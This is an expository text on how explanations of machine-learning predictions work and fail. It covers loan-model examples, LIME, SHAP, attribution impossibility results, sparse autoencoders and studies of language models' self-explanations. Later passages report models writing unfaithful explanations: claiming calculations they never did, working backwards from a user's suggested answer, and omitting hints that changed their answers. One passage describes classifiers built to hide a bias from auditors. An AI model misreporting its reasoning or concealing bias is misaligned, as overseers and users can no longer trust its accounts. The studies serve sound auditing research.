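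Suppose, implausibly, that applicants repay exactly when they have a job or a home but not both, and that all four combinations are equally common. An officer who can consider only one answer at a time learns nothing from the file about who will repay, because half of applicants repay whether or not they have a job, and the same is true of having a home. If a program adds the note "has exactly one of the two", the usable information rises from 0 bits to 1, although the note contains nothing that wasn't already in the file.

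Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect agent that explanations can help. One gets only a blurred version of the information in the features, and the other has accurate beliefs but doesn't always choose the best action. A third kind knows nothing about how features, labels and correct answers are related, so it gains nothing unless the explanation directly includes information about the correct answer, such as the probability that the label is right.

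Real people can fall far short of the ideal. In an experiment described in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), a model's predictions contained about 65% of the value that an ideal agent could get from all the available information. People's decisions contained about 15% without the predictions and only about 30% with them, so people failed to use most of the value in the predictions.

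Because people start below the limit, an explanation can improve their decisions just by persuading them to follow the model more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of the incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which isn't a significant difference. The odds of a correct decision rose by about 16%, but people showed no sign of getting better at catching the AI's mistakes. This result fits Theorem 2 but doesn't test it directly, because the participants may have known something about the task.

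### Is the label the model's best prediction?

Theorem 2 also assumes that the predicted label is the best prediction the model can give. If the model contains information that could improve the label, an explanation might reveal it, and even the alien could benefit.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a small language model that clearly violates this assumption. They asked it whether 1,200 conclusions followed logically from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its labels didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. Before answering, the model computes a score for "yes" and another for "no". When one valid and one invalid conclusion were picked at random, the gap between these scores was larger for the valid one about 89% of the time. The labels didn't reflect this difference because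 the model's cut-off between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place.

Treating the half of the conclusions with the larger gaps as valid, and the other half as invalid, gave the right answer 81% of the time. An alien who could see the gaps and knew only that half of the conclusions were valid would improve from 50% to 81% without understanding any logic.

The assumption held up much better for larger models from the same family. When a model with 4 billion parameters had to choose between "yes" and "no", it was right 92.3% of the time, and correcting the cut-off raised this only to 92.7%.

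Some studies suggest that models also contain knowledge that doesn't reach their output scores. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three language models around 1,700 factual questions and trained a classifier on the models' internal values to recognise correct answers. The classifier ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably than the models' output probabilities did, with an average relative improvement of 40% and a range of 14% to 57% across the models. For 9% of the questions, it put the correct answer first even though the model hadn't produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

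This is weaker evidence against the assumption than it seems, because the researchers trained the classifier on answers already marked as right or wrong. That gave it information about the truth from outside the model, like the accuracy figures that helped the alien. Other researchers have also found smaller advantages for internal signals. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that internal signals were much better than output-based ones only on questions about popular misconceptions, where internal signals scored 0.93 and output-based ones scored 0.48 (guessing scores 0.5). On three other sets of questions, a model's own estimate of whether it was right scored 0.93 to 0.95, about as well as the internal signals.

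Even when a label is the model's best prediction, it may leave out information the model has about its likely errors. Suppose a bank's model refuses 100 applicants. For 50 of them, it correctly estimates a 95% chance that refusing is right, and for the other 50 it correctly estimates a 55% chance. About 25 of the refusals are wrong, and 22 or 23 of those are in the second group. If wrongly refusing an applicant is as bad as wrongly approving one, an officer without other information should still follow every label. But an officer who saw the estimates would know which files to send for a second opinion, provided someone had checked against real outcomes that the estimates were accurate.

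Theorem 2 doesn't account for this because its proof treats g as known, while a person who sees one label doesn't know g. The theorem holds for yes-or-no guesses about whether a label is wrong, but a score can still improve a person's judgement of how likely the label is to be wrong.

### An experiment with named and unnamed features

To see how intuition affects the use of explanations, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight profiles, half of people in their twenties with a master's degree and half of people in their late forties with only a middle school education. Participants also saw a predicted label and an explanation that highlighted one of the two features. For 106 participants, the researchers hid what the features meant, calling them "feature A" and "feature B" and giving values such as 0.85.

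The researchers made up the labels and explanations, and the profiles had no correct answers. The experiment therefore measured how often people agreed with the labels but couldn't measure whether they caught mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't directly test their theorems.

People agreed with 70.64% of the labels when the features were anonymous and 54.32% when the features were named. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that people rely more on a model when they lack intuitions about the task.

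However, an appendix table lists agreement rates for the anonymous group that range from 39% to 49% across the eight profiles and average 45%, not 70.64%. The table seems to contain standard deviations instead of averages. For example, if 84 of the 106 people agreed with a label, the standard deviation of their yes-or-no answers would be 40.75%, exactly the table's figure for the first profile. The other seven figures also match standard deviations for whole numbers of people. The standard deviation would be the same if 22 people had agreed instead of 84, but taking the larger number for each profile gives an average of exactly 70.64%, and no other combination does. The figure in the main text is therefore probably right.

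These recalculated numbers allow a more detailed comparison of the two groups. The figures for named features cover the 70 people who believed that income rises with education and age, and that education matters more.

| Label | Highlighted feature | Agreement, named features | Agreement, anonymous features (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits intuition | Education | 90.7% | 75.5% |
| Fits intuition | Age | 83.6% | 62.7% |
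| Contradicts intuition | Education | 22.1% | 64.6% |
| Contradicts intuition | Age | 25.0% | 79.7% |

People who knew what the features meant agreed with the label more often than the anonymous group when it fitted their intuitions, and far less often when it didn't. Their overall agreement was lower because the researchers had designed half of the labels to contradict intuition. With more plausible labels, it could have been higher than the anonymous group's. The experiment shows that people without intuitions accept plausible and implausible labels at similar rates, but not that they generally rely more on a model.

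The anonymous participants agreed with about 78% of labels when the highlighted feature's value and the predicted income were both high or both low, but with about 64% when one was high and the other low. They apparently assumed that bigger numbers meant more money, so they weren't quite like the alien, either.

The best evidence that explanations had an effect comes from the first two rows of the table, where the labels were the same and only the highlighted feature differed. People with the expected intuitions agreed 90.71% of the time when the explanation highlighted education and 83.57% when it highlighted age, a statistically significant difference. Most of the drop came from the young graduates. When the model predicted a high income for them, 86% of people agreed if the explanation highlighted their education and 74% if it highlighted their youth. If those graduates earned more than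 $50,000, the people who changed their minds would have rejected a correct label because the reason for it looked wrong.

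## What does each kind of explanation reveal that the label does not?

Each format for explaining a predicted label eliminates different rules that the model might be following. The refused applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 32 is a good test case because we know the bank's formula. The bank calculates a score of 2 × income − 3 × debt − 10 and approves the applicant if the score is above 0.

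### One refusal explained six ways

The label "refuse" fits all five rules we compared at the start: the loan formula, the debt limit of 30, the income limit of 60, the ratio limit (debt of at most half of income), and refusing everyone. The table lists the rules that still fit once the officer also has an explanation.

| Explanation | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|
| Confidence: the probability of approval is 35% | all five |
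| Gradient: 2 for income, −3 for debt | loan formula |
| Counterfactual: a debt of 29 would bring approval | loan formula, debt limit |
| Two counterfactuals: a debt of 29 or an income of 54 would bring approval | loan formula |
| Rule: the bank refuses everyone with an income of at most 52 and a debt of at least 32 | all five |
| Past cases: "refuse" for income 48 and debt 31, "approve" for income 55 and debt 30 | loan formula, debt limit |
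| The full formula | loan formula |

For the confidence figure, we assume the bank converts the score to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score/10)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A score of −6 becomes about 35%. With a debt of 90, the same applicant would get about 1 in 66 million, so the officer can now tell a narrow rejection from a clear one. But an applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 12 also scores −6, as does one with an income of 80 and a debt of 52, so the officer still can't tell what caused this applicant's rejection or which change would help. If the bank divided the score by 20 instead of 10, every label would stay the same, but this applicant's probability would be 43%.

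The gradient shows that income raises the score, that debt lowers it, and that a thousand of debt counts one and a half times as much as a thousand of income. Under the ratio limit, debt would count twice as much as income, and the other three rules ignore at least one of the two inputs. The gradient doesn't locate the cut-off, because a bank that demanded 100 more points would have the same gradient. An officer who also knows the score can work out that the applicant needs just over 3 thousand more in income or just over 2 thousand less in debt, provided the weights don't change over that range.

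It matters whether the gradient describes the score or the probability. When the probability is near 35%, an extra thousand of income raises it by about 4.6 percentage points. For the applicant with a debt of 90, the same increase adds almost nothing, so an officer could wrongly conclude that the model ignores income.

Counterfactuals locate points on the boundary between approval and refusal. This applicant would get the loan with an income above 53 or a debt below 30. If the officer knows that the boundary is a straight line, two points are enough to determine it and every applicant's label. One point isn't enough, which is why the debt limit remains in the table. There are also endless counterfactuals to choose from. An income of 52 with a debt of 31 would also lead to approval, but an applicant who can't pay off any debt needs a counterfactual that changes only income.

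The rule in the table gives the label for every applicant in a region. The officer can predict a refusal for an income of 30 and a debt of 60 without arithmetic or assumptions about the shape of the boundary. The rule in the table eliminates many rules based on something else, such as a postcode, but it eliminates none of the five in our list, because they all refuse everyone in this region. The officer could also easily mistake it for the complete policy, but the bank refuses some applicants outside the region too, such as one with an income of 60 and a debt of 40.

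Similar past cases are labels for inputs that somebody else picked. The first case in the table adds nothing, because all five rules would refuse that applicant, while the second eliminates three rules. If the officer sees whether past applicants repaid rather than how the model labelled them, the cases are evidence about the true rule or the training data. Neither kind of case reveals the model's weights. Past cases can still help with the decision itself. In Guo and colleagues' biopsy example, an ideal decision-maker who saw only the explanation would gain more from a similar case than from a list of feature weights, although both contained much less information about the disease than the patient's full data.

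Only the formula determines every label and score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that a simple model is its own best explanation. But the experiment with the eight-feature apartment formula showed that the model has to be very simple for this to hold.

### When the boundary bends

Now suppose the bank computes two scores and uses the smaller one. The first is the same 2 × income − 3 × debt − 10. The second is 120 − 3 × debt, which is above 0 only if the debt is below 40. Our applicant's second score is 24, so the smaller one is still −6. The probability, the gradient, the counterfactuals, the rule and the past cases in the table all stay the same.

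An officer who assumed the gradient applied to everyone would now make serious mistakes. For an applicant with an income of 200 and a debt of 45, the old formula gives 255 points. The new model gives −15, which means a refusal that no amount of extra income would change.

The counterfactuals and past cases remain true because each describes what the model does with one input, but they no longer determine the rest of the boundary. The rule also remains true, but only because it holds for every applicant in the region. Methods such as Anchor estimate their rules from samples, so those rules may have exceptions. The gradient is reliable for small changes to this applicant's file but may be wrong for larger ones.

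Some models, such as those built from decision trees, have no useful gradient because their output changes in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Large neural networks have formulas that are far too long to read. The two best-known methods for such models, LIME and SHAP, produce feature attributions, which give each part of the input a weight for its influence on the output.

### How LIME assigns weights

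*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, which replaces the model with a simple one that behaves similarly near a single case. To explain a document's label, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words removed and runs the model on each. It then looks for a weighted sum of a few words that reproduces the model's outputs as closely as possible, with copies that resemble the original counting for more. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

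If LIME used the score of the original loan model, it would find weights of 2 and −3, because a weighted sum fits that model perfectly. With the two-score model, the weights depend on the size of the neighbourhood LIME uses around the case. For an applicant with an income of 70, the second score is the smaller one, so a small change in income makes no difference. LIME therefore gives income a weight of 0 in a narrow neighbourhood, and a weight between 0 and 2 in a wider one that includes incomes below 65, where the first score is the smaller one.

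Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no weighted sum that fits if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggest measuring the fit and reporting it with the explanation. What LIME can explain also depends on the parts the input is divided into. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, LIME can't explain this by highlighting patches of the picture, because the colour is everywhere.

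The best example in "Why Should I Trust You?" of what LIME can reveal is a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave high weights to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer could have read many correct labels without suspecting that the classifier relied on such words.

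### How SHAP assigns weights

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. The size of each change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

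Suppose a bank approves only applicants who have both a job and a home. Half of applicants have a job, half have a home, and the two are unrelated, so the average approval rate is 25%. For an applicant who has both, revealing the job first raises the expected rate to 50%, and then revealing the home raises it to 100%. In the other order, the home adds 25 points and the job adds 50. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 37.5 points, and together they account for the whole rise from 25% to 100%.

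For a weighted sum of unrelated features, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut in which a feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. The result therefore depends on which group is averaged. Here are the attributions for our refused applicant with three invented comparison groups.

| Average income and debt in the group | Average score | Attribution to income | Attribution to debt | Applicant's score |
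|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 20 | 50 | −20 | −36 | −6 |
| 40 and 40 | −50 | +20 | +24 | −6 |
| 80 and 30 | 60 | −60 | −6 | −6 |

All three rows are correct. In the second row, debt counts in the applicant's favour because 32 is below the group's average of 40. An applicant could easily read +24 as a reason not to pay anything off, although every thousand repaid would still add 3 points.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of attributions has three properties they consider desirable. The attributions account for the model's exact output, and a missing feature gets an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with the others, that feature's attribution must not fall. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this proof leaves open the important choice of what the model's output should be when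 some features are unknown. The comparison group is part of that choice.

Anyone using SHAP also has to choose how to treat related features. If people in postcode 4100 tend to have large debts, learning an applicant's postcode changes what we expect their score to be, even if the model never uses postcodes. One version of SHAP counts this change and can give the postcode a weight, while another treats the features as unrelated and gives it none. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank's program uses postcodes needs the second version.

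Attributions can also be right about the model and still mislead people about the subject. Suppose the income on file includes a one-off bonus that is unrelated to whether people repay. A good model would subtract the bonus to recover the applicant's regular income, so the bonus would have a negative weight. An officer might wrongly conclude that people with bonuses are bad borrowers. Statisticians call a feature like the bonus a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists methods known to give weight to suppressors, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations.

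### No better than guessing

People who read an attribution usually want to know what would happen if a feature changed, but SHAP can produce the same attributions for two models that respond to that change in opposite ways.

Suppose half of the comparison group has a debt of 8 and the other half has a debt of 32. With the loan formula, our applicant's debt gets an attribution of −36. A second bank uses the same formula except for debts between 28 and 36, where its score rises by 3 points for each extra thousand of debt and matches the first bank's score at 32. SHAP runs the model only with debts from the applicant's file or the comparison group, here 8 and 32, so it gives −36 for both banks. But paying off 2 thousand would raise the applicant's score by 6 points at the first bank and lower it by 6 points at the second.

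Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the case. If the model can be moderately complicated, as any ordinary neural network can, no way of reading these attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model behaves near the case.

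This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that people could only guess about the models they actually use. But they can't tell from the attributions alone whether their model is one of the bad cases. If they know that the model is a weighted sum, they can work out its weights. With an average debt of 20, for instance, they can divide the attribution of −36 by the difference of 12 to get the weight of −3. The theorem also doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they don't have to add up to anything. They give the right direction for small enough changes.

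Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model again to find out. An applicant who wonders whether paying off 3 thousand would be enough needs one more label, the one for a debt of 29 thousand. SHAP works by running the model on many altered inputs, so direct queries needn't take more computation.

But people can test only the possibilities they have thought of. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. Few people would think to test an ID number, but a list of feature weights might show it at the top. The researchers who studied chest X-rays used both approaches. They noticed the side markers on saliency maps, then tested the markers by swapping them.

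### Features that matter together

A separate weight for each feature can't express how features combine. Suppose a bank approves people who have either a job or a home but refuses those who have both or neither, and all four combinations are equally common. For an applicant with both, SHAP gives −25 percentage points to the job and −25 to the home. Because both weights are negative, a reader could wrongly conclude that losing both would help the applicant more than losing one.

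According to *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), weights for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, while weights for groups of features can succeed. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues relies on more complicated functions, so this result extends the problem to simpler ones.

Combinations are especially important in language. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. Highlighting the name "Rodney" doesn't show that the model matched the name in the claim to the same name in the evidence. Newer methods highlight pairs of words or phrases to show such links.

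Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared these formats on two language models. As a substitute for a human reader, they trained a second network to predict each model's labels with and without explanations. Linked phrases helped this network the most. Single words did better on another test, which measured how often the label changed when the researchers removed the highlighted text. Because the second network also received explanations for the cases it had to predict, leakage may account for some of its improvement, although the researchers argue that highlights of the input contain no extra information.

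### When methods disagree

A developer can run several attribution methods on the same prediction and get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often run into this. Most didn't mind if the numbers differed, since different methods use different scales. They considered it a disagreement if the methods chose different top features, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs.

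The researchers then compared six methods on several models. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions of a photograph mattered. But two gradient methods produced practically unrelated rankings of individual pixels, with a correlation of 0.001.

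Krishna and colleagues also asked people who work with explanations to choose between conflicting ones. In 86% of the responses, they relied on an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Newer work on credit also finds that explanation methods disagree. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features for predicting defaults, but LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home outright, ranked eleventh in SHAP. The paper warns against averaging the two rankings because the result wouldn't be a consensus. *XALIGN* (2026), whose case studies include German loan applicants, found that LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes disagreed even about whether a feature helped or hurt.

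Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The gradient of the loan formula describes the effect of one more thousand, and it gives debt more weight than income. SHAP with the third comparison group describes how this applicant differs from that group, and it gives income ten times as much weight as debt. *GRANITE* (2026) builds on work that traced much of the disagreement between methods to differences in how they divide credit when features act together and how they treat correlated features. An officer could still be misled, since a display rarely explains what its bars measure.

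Small technical decisions also affect the weights. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations based on a feature's exact value with explanations based on ranges, as when a bank records age in bands. In one condition, SHAP attributions changed substantially in 94% of cases although the predicted label stayed the same. The order of the features was more stable than the size of their weights. Rerunning LIME on the same case changed its feature order more than switching to ranges did, because each run uses new random samples.

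Attributions can also differ between equally accurate models. In *Signal or noise?*, researchers trained networks to classify recordings of the heart's electrical activity, changing only the random starting point. The heatmaps of different networks had an average correlation of 0.52. They may have differed because the networks used different parts of the recording. The heatmaps also didn't show whether a highlighted wave mattered because of its height, shape or timing, which a doctor would want to know.

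### Explanations that hide a bias

The mistakes described so far were accidental, but a company under investigation may have a reason to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided real cases purely by race or gender, yet both methods produced harmless-looking explanations for them.

An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on these explanations alone when the bank controls the model. The predicted labels for real people would have exposed the bias in this study. If a lender approves every man in a sample and refuses every woman, counting approvals by sex reveals a pattern that the individual explanations could conceal.

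### Descriptions of internal features

None of the formats discussed so far identifies the mechanism. LIME and SHAP use only inputs and outputs, so the three small networks that computed the same loan score would all get the same SHAP attributions. Even the full formula doesn't show which of the three networks the bank uses.

To learn about the mechanism, researchers have to examine the values inside the model. A single neuron can be hard to interpret because it can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal values as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. They call these items features, although they are patterns inside the model and not entries in an applicant's file. They describe each feature, for example as "insults", based on the inputs that activate it most strongly.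 The description is a hypothesis, which they can test by changing the feature and seeing how the output changes.

Guo and colleagues measured how much such features could help in an audit. They trained two networks on online comments and included toxic comments for only one of them. Qwen3-14B, a language model standing in for human judges, saw an input and the network's most important internal features for it, and had to decide whether that network had learned from toxic comments. The table gives the increase in Qwen3-14B's accuracy compared with having no features, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

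| Internal features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

An ideal decision-maker would have gained almost all of the possible benefit from the first three features. The language model kept improving after that but still ended up well below the ideal, so it failed to use much of the information it had. People might do better or worse, and we can't tell which from this experiment. The experiment also tested a narrow question, with two possible answers and a bias that the researchers had planted. A judge could answer correctly after noticing a feature for insults, without knowing how the network turned that feature into an output.

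By mid-2024, researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters, but in their late 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list several basic problems with sparse autoencoders. Some features never activate, and others duplicate each other. A broad concept may split into several narrow features, or its feature may fail to activate on examples where a narrower one activates instead. Features can also change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random starting point, so two auditors examining the same network could find different features. Barez and colleagues warn that a partial or mistaken account of a model's internals can create false confidence, and they treat these methods as an addition to behavioural tests, not a replacement.

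## Do a language model's own explanations reveal more than its answers?

Explaining a classifier's label takes a separate method such as LIME or SHAP. A loan officer who uses a language model can instead ask it why it refused an applicant. The reply is easier to read than a list of weights, but it is another output of the same model and may not describe what produced the refusal.

### Reasons before the answer and after it

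A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the pieces that follow. If the model writes out reasons before answering, called a chain of thought, those reasons can affect the answer. Suppose the bank's model writes "the ceiling for this income is 30 and the debt is 32", and then "refuse". The words about the ceiling were part of its input when it produced the refusal. But so was the applicant's postcode, which could have affected the refusal without appearing in the chain of thought.

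If the model explains itself only after answering, the explanation can't have affected the answer. The model writes it from the file and its own answer, and a different language model could do the same. The first model's explanation might still be better, because that model can still access some of the internal values behind its answer. Researchers disagree about whether this helps.

Either kind of explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what produced the output. An explanation can also correctly describe the decision function, which maps inputs to outputs, but be wrong about the mechanism that computes it.

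### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares a language model's answer to a sum with its stated reason and the mechanism behind it. The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it got there, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The researchers then traced which internal features had led to the answer and found two parallel paths. One estimates the total at about 92, and the other uses the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. Neither path adds the numbers column by column.

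Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such examples, so it developed its own method.

The school method of addition gives the correct total for any two numbers, so someone who believed the model's explanation would correctly predict its answer whenever the model adds correctly. The explanation would therefore get full marks on a simulation test, even though it is wrong about the mechanism.

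The traced mechanism isn't certain either. Even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a different mechanism for three other models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, and it also differs from the school method. These models represent numbers as points on a spiral and seem to add them much as we add hours on a clock, where five hours after 9 is 2.

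A model's chain of thought can also misdescribe how it reached its answer. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers saw it compute the square root of 64 internally, which matched its written steps. But when it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no trace of that calculation. In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude worked backwards from 4 and wrote 0.8 for the cosine, because the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5.

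### Hints the model leaves out

Tracing takes hours of work even for a short prompt. In a quicker test, researchers ask a question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two language models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Some prompts contained a forum post whose author wanted to know if they had behaved badly, followed by the user's own opinion. Others were multiple-choice exam questions with a hint, such as a professor's view of the answer. The researchers sampled ten answers with each hint and ten without. For each model and type of prompt, they collected 150 cases in which the hint had a large effect and 150 in which it had little or none. In every case, the answer agreed with the hint. They then asked the model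 why it had given that answer.

The table shows how often the explanation attributed the answer to the hint. The trained versions had practised writing explanations based on experiments with their own behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, read the same conversations and explained them as an outside observer.

| Explanation written by | Forum posts: hint mattered | Forum posts: hint didn't matter | Exam questions: hint mattered | Exam questions: hint didn't matter |
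|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 90% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

Without training, the two models mentioned a hint in 0% to 38% of the cases where it had changed their answer. The researchers had switched off the models' long chains of thought, so these rates apply only to explanations written after the answer.

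An explanation can mention the hint and still be unfaithful. On the forum posts, Opus 4.8 always attributed its answer to the user's opinion, even when the opinion had made no difference. The trained version of Qwen3-8B did almost the same. An auditor who checked only the cases where the hint changed the answer would rate both models highly, even though a reader could learn almost nothing from their explanations about which answers depended on the hint.

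Karvonen and colleagues also give examples from Qwen3-8B with its chain of thought switched on. One prompt listed 14 television shows and asked for a short story about two of them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and wrote in its chain of thought that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it only 4 times in 30.

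Another prompt asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 attempts, the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead. In 27 of the 30 chains of thought, it planned the timeline without mentioning how it would portray him. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so we can't tell from them how often such omissions happen.

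### Explanations that improve predictions

An explanation that omits some causes could still help people predict what the model will do. The best evidence that explanations do help comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 language models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families.

Each model read a short description of a case, answered a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and gave an explanation. A second model, the predictor, was given the description and the answer and had to predict how the first model would answer for a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar case came from the same real dataset and differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. The test used 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets, which covered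 heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five models served as predictors.

Explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Because a high baseline leaves little room for improvement, the researchers also calculated the share of the possible gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

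The 18 models' scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the errors. The result was similar when the predictors read chains of thought instead of the explanations meant for users.

The benefit of explanations varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. For some combinations of model and dataset, explanations made no measurable difference or made predictions worse. A score of 100% is impossible because a model may answer the same question differently on different attempts. Someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would score 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations.

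Some explanations were badly misleading. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the four men, which the stated principle can't explain.

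### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation of the answer would have helped the predictors just as much. They replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
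|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations consistently helped the predictors more, and the researchers conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the advantage could come from a model seeing its own chain of thought, but the Gemma models don't write one in advance and still had an advantage. Other models' explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so another model explaining its own identical answer could write most of what helped the predictors.

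Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of privileged knowledge in a different test. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 24,000 examples to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same examples, learned to predict Qwen3-8B equally well. Reversing the models' roles gave the same result. The researchers aren't sure why Li and colleagues (2026) found an advantage for self-prediction in an experiment on hints with the same two models.

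The two results may be compatible. In the first test, the outside model was explaining its own answer and had seen none of the other model's behaviour. In the second, it had been trained on thousands of examples of that behaviour. A model's explanations may reflect its habits, such as giving a lot of weight to age, and an outside model can learn those habits from examples. Only an advantage over an outside model trained this way would be good evidence that the model draws on its internal state.

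### People gained much less than model judges

The predictors in these experiments were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people, using yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered question, first without its explanation and then with it.

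The 28 participants predicted 61.4% of the answers correctly without explanations and 63.4% with them. That is a difference of about 14 out of 700 predictions in each phase, which could easily be due to chance or a second look. But the participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

When two language models judged the same task using explanations from GPT-4 and two other models, the weaker judge improved by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger by about 15. Scoring may account for part of the difference from the human result. The people had to guess every time, but the judges could apparently decline when they thought they had too little information, so an explanation could raise their scores just by making them answer more often. On one type of question, the weaker judge started at 40.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

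The judges were also poor substitutes for individual people. A judge's prediction matched a person's on about 60% of the questions both answered, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that people could apply to the new question. One explanation mentioned that American schools offer free or reduced-price lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict the answer to a follow-up question about who is guaranteed lunch. But some explanations didn't cover what had changed in the new question, and others drew attention to a detail that turned out not to matter. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

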